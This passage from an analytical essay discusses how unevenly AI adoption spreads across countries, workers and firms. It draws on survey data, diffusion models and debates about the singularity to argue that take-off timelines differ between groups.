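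The evidence on whether men use AI more than women seems to conflict. By July 2025, 52% of ChatGPT users whose first names OpenAI could classify had typically feminine names. Yet *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that women in Denmark were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. The Danish survey took place around the end of 2023, when fewer women used ChatGPT overall, and it asked about work, while OpenAI also counts personal use. OpenAI's worldwide average can also hide national gaps, since users with typically masculine names are still the majority in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali.

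### Workers, employers and benefit

Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from 18,000 workers in 11 occupations to Danish government records, so they knew what each person had earned before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT users had already earned slightly more than non-users, even though they tended to be younger and less experienced. Use also varied widely by occupation. About four fifths of software developers had used ChatGPT, compared with about a third of financial advisers.

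*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces. When employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83% of workers used them, compared with 47% otherwise. Encouragement also narrowed the gaps between groups of workers. This fits what the blog readers described earlier reported, since their use of AI depended mainly on where they worked.

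The follow-up is also one of the few studies to measure benefit. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or working hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out an average effect of more than about 1%. So the large inequality in use hadn't yet produced a measurable inequality in pay. The data end in 2024, and the tools have improved a great deal since. Denmark also has strong unions and collective agreements, which may slow any change in wages.

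Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded and which firms are surveyed. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of American businesses. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the figure jumped to roughly 18%. If the two series are joined in one chart, most of the surge comes from the new wording. Misra and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 78% of organisations used AI, but its respondents come mostly from larger companies, whereas most American businesses are small.

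Measures of AI use can differ widely, as they do in Nigeria. As Nairametrics reports, the World Bank found in 2026 that Nigeria's formal businesses used AI about as much as American ones, and a survey by Google and Ipsos put Nigerians well above a global average of 62%. Yet in September 2025, Nigeria scored only 0.2 on Anthropic's index, a fifth of what its population would suggest. These numbers could all be accurate for different groups of Nigerians. Most Nigerians work outside formal businesses, and surveys like Google's usually reach people who are already online. Microsoft's world figure of 18.8%, by contrast, covers everyone of working age, including people without electricity.

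### How earlier technologies spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively it is used there, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries.

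They rarely had a record of the first telephone or steamship in a country, so they inferred the date from the shape of later growth. Leaving out an adjustment for national income, their equation is roughly

$$\ln y(t) = a + bt + c\,\ln(t - v - D)$$

Here $y$ is the amount of use in year $t$, such as the number of telephones, $v$ is the year of invention, and $D$ is the adoption lag, the number of years after invention before the country began using the technology. The last term makes use grow quickly at first and then more slowly. It adds ten times as much to the growth rate ten years after adoption as it does after a hundred years. If use is still growing unusually fast, the country probably started late. The number $a$ moves the curve up or down without changing its growth rate, so it measures how intensively a country uses the technology once it has it.

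Comin and Mestieri (2018) used this distinction in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, which covers 25 technologies. They found that over two centuries, adoption lags in poor countries moved closer to those in rich countries, but the gap in intensity of use widened. In their model, long lags explain much of the growing income gap of the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explains the gap that opened in the twentieth.

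AI looks like an extreme case of this pattern so far. The lag has almost disappeared for anyone with an internet connection, since people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its launch, but Claude use per person is 46 times as high in Australia as in Haiti. Less than four years of data is too little to tell whether poor countries will follow the same curve later or stay on a lower one. Comin and Hobijn's method can separate a late start from a low level of use only after growth slows, and AI use is still growing almost everywhere.

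## How would uneven spread change the timeline?

If AI transformed some people's lives fifteen years before others', no single date could fit everyone. How long the delays last depends on how fast the technology advances and spreads. Two contributors to the 1998 exchange about Vinge's singularity wrote about this uneven spread.

### Sandberg and Benford

The Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg argued that differences between groups will grow if technology builds on itself and advances faster than knowledge spreads. A new technology gives its first users an advantage, which makes them likely to get the next one early too. But he also listed forces that narrow these differences. Scientists publish results that anyone can read, so poorer groups can skip stages that took others years. People who sell information still have it afterwards, so both sides can gain from the trade. A product that only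 a few can afford is less profitable than one with a mass market. Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, but by 1998 so many people owned one that it no longer impressed anybody. And a small group rarely has every specialist it needs, so it can't easily get far ahead in all fields. Sandberg didn't think either set of forces would always be stronger.

Whether differences grow can depend on whether we measure them in years or in ability. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) suggests a simple model of a country that imports its AI and gradually catches up with the frontier, the best technology anywhere:

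$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,(F - A)$$

$A$ is the country's level, $F$ is the frontier's, and $c$ is larger for countries that trade more and absorb new technology more easily. If the frontier grows at a steady rate $g$, the country eventually settles at a fraction $c/(c+g)$ of the frontier's level. With $c = 0.2$ a year, this gives:

| Time for the frontier to double | Country's level compared with the frontier | Years behind |
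|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 87% | 4.7 |
| 4 years | 54% | 3.6 |
| 1 year | 22% | 2.2 |

When the frontier speeds up, the country is fewer years behind but much further behind in ability. Sandberg's growing differences in ability can therefore occur even as the dates when the frontier and the country reach a given level move closer together. AI might also help countries catch up, for example by translating manuals or teaching engineers, which would raise $c$. But to stay at 87% of a frontier that doubles every year, the country would need a $c$ about 23 times as high.

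The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites research showing that countries' incomes diverged as modern economic growth began, and other research showing that they have converged somewhat in recent decades. Vinge replied to Sandberg that geography would matter less, and that something like a "third world" might be scattered through every country, perhaps "city block by city block".

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity and barely notice it. He expected the few who went through it to still suffer breakdowns and power failures, and to need other people's cooperation to have any physical power.

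Benford is right about the mathematics. The earlier example in which output goes to infinity in year 16 follows the equation $dY/dt = Y^2/16$. Suppose resistance grows with output, so that

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \frac{Y^2}{16}\left(1 - \frac{Y}{K}\right)$$

Output now levels off at $K$ instead of becoming infinite. If $K$ is 1,000, output still rises from 16 to 900 in about thirteen months, which anyone living through it would call sudden. If $K$ is 20, output never doubles within a year. So resistance prevents a sudden rise only if it is strong and starts early.

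In the open discussion of Vinge's idea, the physicist Michael Nielsen objected that a superintelligence might get around the resistance. He also asked what would stop the rest of humanity from following after any interruption. But he found it useful that Benford had suggested change may happen on different timescales for an individual and a large group, and that each needs a separate argument.

### Three groups and a date that fits none of them

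Suppose AI spreads through three groups. An early group has 15% of the world's people, a middle group has 35% and a late group has 50%. In each group, the share who have adopted AI follows a logistic curve with a steepness of 0.5 a year, so it takes nearly nine years to rise from 10% to 90%. (Economists often use this curve. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), for example, uses it for the share of automatable tasks that firms automate.) The early group reaches 50% in mid-2028, the middle group in mid-2033 and the late group in mid-2043.

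The world as a whole reaches 50% adoption in early 2038, when 99% of the early group, 91% of the middle group and 6% of the late group have adopted AI. Each group reaches 50% at least four years before or after that date, so a forecast of 2038 would be accurate only for the world as a whole.

The total also grows in surges, although adoption within each group is smooth. World adoption rises by about 5 percentage points a year in 2033, slows to 3 points in early 2038, and speeds up again to more than 6 points in 2043. It takes nearly 18 years to go from 10% to 90%, twice as long as in any one group. Growth slows in 2038 because the middle group has nearly finished and the late group has barely begun, but someone who watched only the world total might think that AI had stalled.

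Convergence would shorten the delays. The table keeps the early group's date fixed and changes how far behind the others are:

| Delays for the middle and late groups | Early | Middle | Late | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 2.5 and 7.5 years | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 | 2033 |
| 5 and 15 years | 2028 | 2033 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10 and 30 years | 2028 | 2038 | 2058 | 2048 |

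Halving the delays brings the date for the world as a whole forward by five years without any improvement in the technology. Two forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do could therefore differ by twenty years about when it will have changed the world.

The world's date also depends on where we draw the boundaries between groups. If the middle group had 45% of the world's people and the late group 40%, the world would reach the 50% mark more than two years earlier, even though each group's own date would stay the same.

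The late group might also never catch up, just as poor countries have kept using many older technologies less intensively than rich ones. If adoption in the late group levels off at 40%, that half of humanity never reaches 50%, but the date for the world as a whole moves later by only about a year, to 2039.

A fifteen-year delay would be surprising for simple use of AI, because the Global South is only about four years behind the North by Microsoft's figures. A delay that long is more plausible for deeper changes, such as reorganising hospitals or courts around AI.

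### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for long delays in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the world as electricity did, but they think this will take decades. They argue that AI spreads slowly because its spread depends on "the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

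*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms adopt the tool widely. In his slides, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the later adaptation of organisations, laws and norms. Each stage has its own speed limit, so speeding up the first stage doesn't remove the limits on later ones.

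Slow adoption can also delay invention. Narayanan thinks AI has learnt most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic but critical review, compares AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took two decades because their developers had to test each version on real roads. If most valuable work resembles driving, the most advanced AI can't get far ahead of what ordinary people use.

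Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headlines about rapid adoption. In August 2024, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, nearly a year after OpenAI released them. "Deployment is not diffusion," they write. A company can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may not use it.

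Those figures are out of date, since people now use AI agents for much more work. But newer abilities wouldn't refute the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. The better test is how long each industry takes to put an existing ability to use, which varies widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches doctors in research studies often needs another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training. Small and medium-sized firms employ 60% of the world's workers, and many of these firms lack the expertise or money to install AI. AI can therefore change occupations and firms at different times, even within one city.

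The main dispute is whether advanced AI would face the same barriers. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but an AI might adapt itself to the existing factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the view that such systems could learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. That would remove much of the training and integration work, but probably not the wait for regulators or courts. Second Thoughts adds that a few reckless startups or lightly regulated countries might adopt AI quickly and out-compete everyone else, much as Uber ignored taxi laws. The slowest firms might then close instead of adopting AI late.

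History gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, but it doesn't settle how long the delays will last this time. Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow* finds that the major economic transitions all took a long time, but each was faster than the last.

### A laboratory is its own first customer

Even if most organisations take decades to adopt AI, the companies that build it can use a new model on the day they finish it. They don't have to persuade a cautious buyer, and their staff already program AI systems. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. If that happens, slow adoption by the public would do little to slow research. A laboratory's staff are too few to affect any world average, so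 the three-group calculation would show nothing unusual even while the laboratories advanced quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are mostly outside the AI itself, so improving its design can't remove them. This is more convincing for deploying AI than for building it, because software research happens largely inside the laboratory and its main outside constraint is computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that their whole thesis could be wrong, and say this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

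Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that real self-improvement won't produce a fast take-off, even though AI is abruptly changing engineering and research jobs and two or three laboratories are pulling ahead of the others. If so, the laboratories would stay some years ahead of the public, but the gap might not grow very quickly.

### What shortens the delay and what lengthens it

Falling prices currently do the most to even out access to AI. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. By March 2025, a faster and better model cost about $0.04 per million, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold a year, someone who can pay a hundredth as much as a rich customer gets the same ability two years later. If the price only halves each year, the wait is more than six and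 a half years.

Prices may not keep falling this fast. In his newsletter, Clark discusses an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing power could become more than ten times as expensive because AI systems will need so much of it. A tenfold rise would cancel about a year of recent price cuts. It would hurt poor users most, since they are the first to stop buying when prices rise.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also shorten the delay. The best of them are a few months behind the best closed models. For example, Clark reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 came third, behind Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in a test of how well AI could speed up software for Huawei's Ascend chips. A few months hardly matters when the delays between countries are five or fifteen years, but it matters more at the frontier. On a measure that doubles every four months, a model six months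 behind is at just over a third of the leader's level. Most people can't afford the hardware to run a large open-weight model, so they benefit mainly because competing companies can offer the model cheaply and its developer can't withdraw it.

American limits on chip exports work in the opposite direction, because they make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run the largest models. They also give those companies a reason to get more out of Chinese chips. The software Clark describes is meant to do this, and he calls it an ingredient for self-improving AI in China. The best model in the test, Opus, is American, so a country that can't buy the best chips might still use a foreign AI to improve its own AI.

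Some developers also give their strongest models only to selected users, at least at first, because they fear that others would misuse them. Everyone else has to wait months or more. Narayanan thinks that attempts to stop AI from spreading make shocks "much more sudden when they do occur", presumably because people have had no practice with weaker versions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that many parties, within and across countries, keep access to frontier AI, so that nobody gains extreme power. Immediate release may still be unsafe, since a model that helps its users break into computers helps attackers as well as defenders. Selected access gives defenders a head start, but it also keeps outsiders behind insiders for longer.

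For people who are already online, prices and open-weight models will probably keep delays in access to a year or two. They won't do much for a clinic waiting for regulatory approval or a firm that has to retrain its staff, and those delays could last a decade.

### Does inequality slow the frontier?

Late adopters might slow AI development for everyone, because they aren't yet paying for it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that laboratories need wide adoption to justify what they spend on frontier models, and that court cases, old computer systems and cultural adjustment all delay that adoption.

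The effect of late adoption depends heavily on who adopts late. Suppose people in the early group spend $100 a year each on AI, people in the middle group $20 and people in the late group $2. The early group then provides 65% of the revenue and the late group only 4%, although the late group has half the world's people. Losing the late group's money entirely would barely affect developers, but their revenue would suffer noticeably if banks and insurers in rich countries took ten years to reorganise their work. Slow firms in rich countries therefore hold back AI development much more than poverty elsewhere does.

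Rapid adoption could also reduce spending. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* models an economy in which AI replaces workers faster than institutions adapt, and governments redistribute too little of the gains. In the model, this causes a financial and economic contraction, and its depth depends on how quickly governments respond. Such a slump would probably make investors more reluctant to pay for new data centres. With slower adoption, institutions would have time to adapt to the job losses.

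Political resistance is harder to predict. Benford expected "outraged humanity" to threaten the few who pulled ahead, and local opposition has already stopped some American data centres. Opposition also comes from people who aren't missing out. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior staff at the major Western laboratories, asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

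Inequality could instead speed up progress at the frontier by concentrating money, chips and talent in a few places. A laboratory with a hundred thousand chips can run experiments that a hundred laboratories with a thousand chips each could not. If computing power becomes scarce, the richest companies will outbid everyone else for it, and the higher prices that delay poor users will also help to concentrate research. Vinge expected something similar in 1993, when he wrote that truly productive work was becoming the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity".

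Sandberg objected that a small group would lack specialists. This was a good argument in 1998, but it gets weaker as AI can do more of the specialists' work. A small group would still have to get its chips, electricity and machinery from the rest of the economy. So concentration probably speeds up software research more than work that requires factories.

### Soft for some people and sudden for others

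A take-off can be soft for the people who build AI and sudden for everyone else. Suppose a laboratory's best model gains 15 points a year on the Epoch index, but the laboratory releases none of its models for eighteen months. Its staff see an improvement of just over one point a month. The public sees no change until the release, and then a jump of 22.5 points in a day, which is larger than the 17-point gap between the best models of August 2025 and September 2026.

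Governments may also be outsiders. The report of a July 2025 meeting on automated AI research warned of "strategic surprise" (discussed in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 443*). A government with many experts could still misjudge the frontier if it knew only about released products.

Even without secrecy, new AI abilities can feel overwhelming because they reach everyone online at once, and people have to decide straight away whether to use them. This can happen even if most people decide not to, and even if their work changes very little in the following year. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how people got used to the internet while they waited for computers to become cheaper, often trying it at work or at a friend's house first.

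Countries that adopt late may also change faster once they start, because they get mature technology. If the late group's adoption curve had a steepness of 1 instead of 0.5, adoption would rise from 10% to 90% in about four and a half years instead of nine. People there would start with the AI of around 2040, without first living with weaker versions for fifteen years as the early group did.

Conversely, if Max More was right that even a sudden superintelligence would have to work through slow human institutions, a laboratory's staff might see a hard take-off while hospital patients noticed only a gradual improvement in medicine.

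"Sudden" can mean that a change is fast or that nobody saw it coming. Change might be fast for people in the late group, but they would have years of news from other countries to learn from. If a laboratory's take-off happened in private, even a rich country's government might have no warning.
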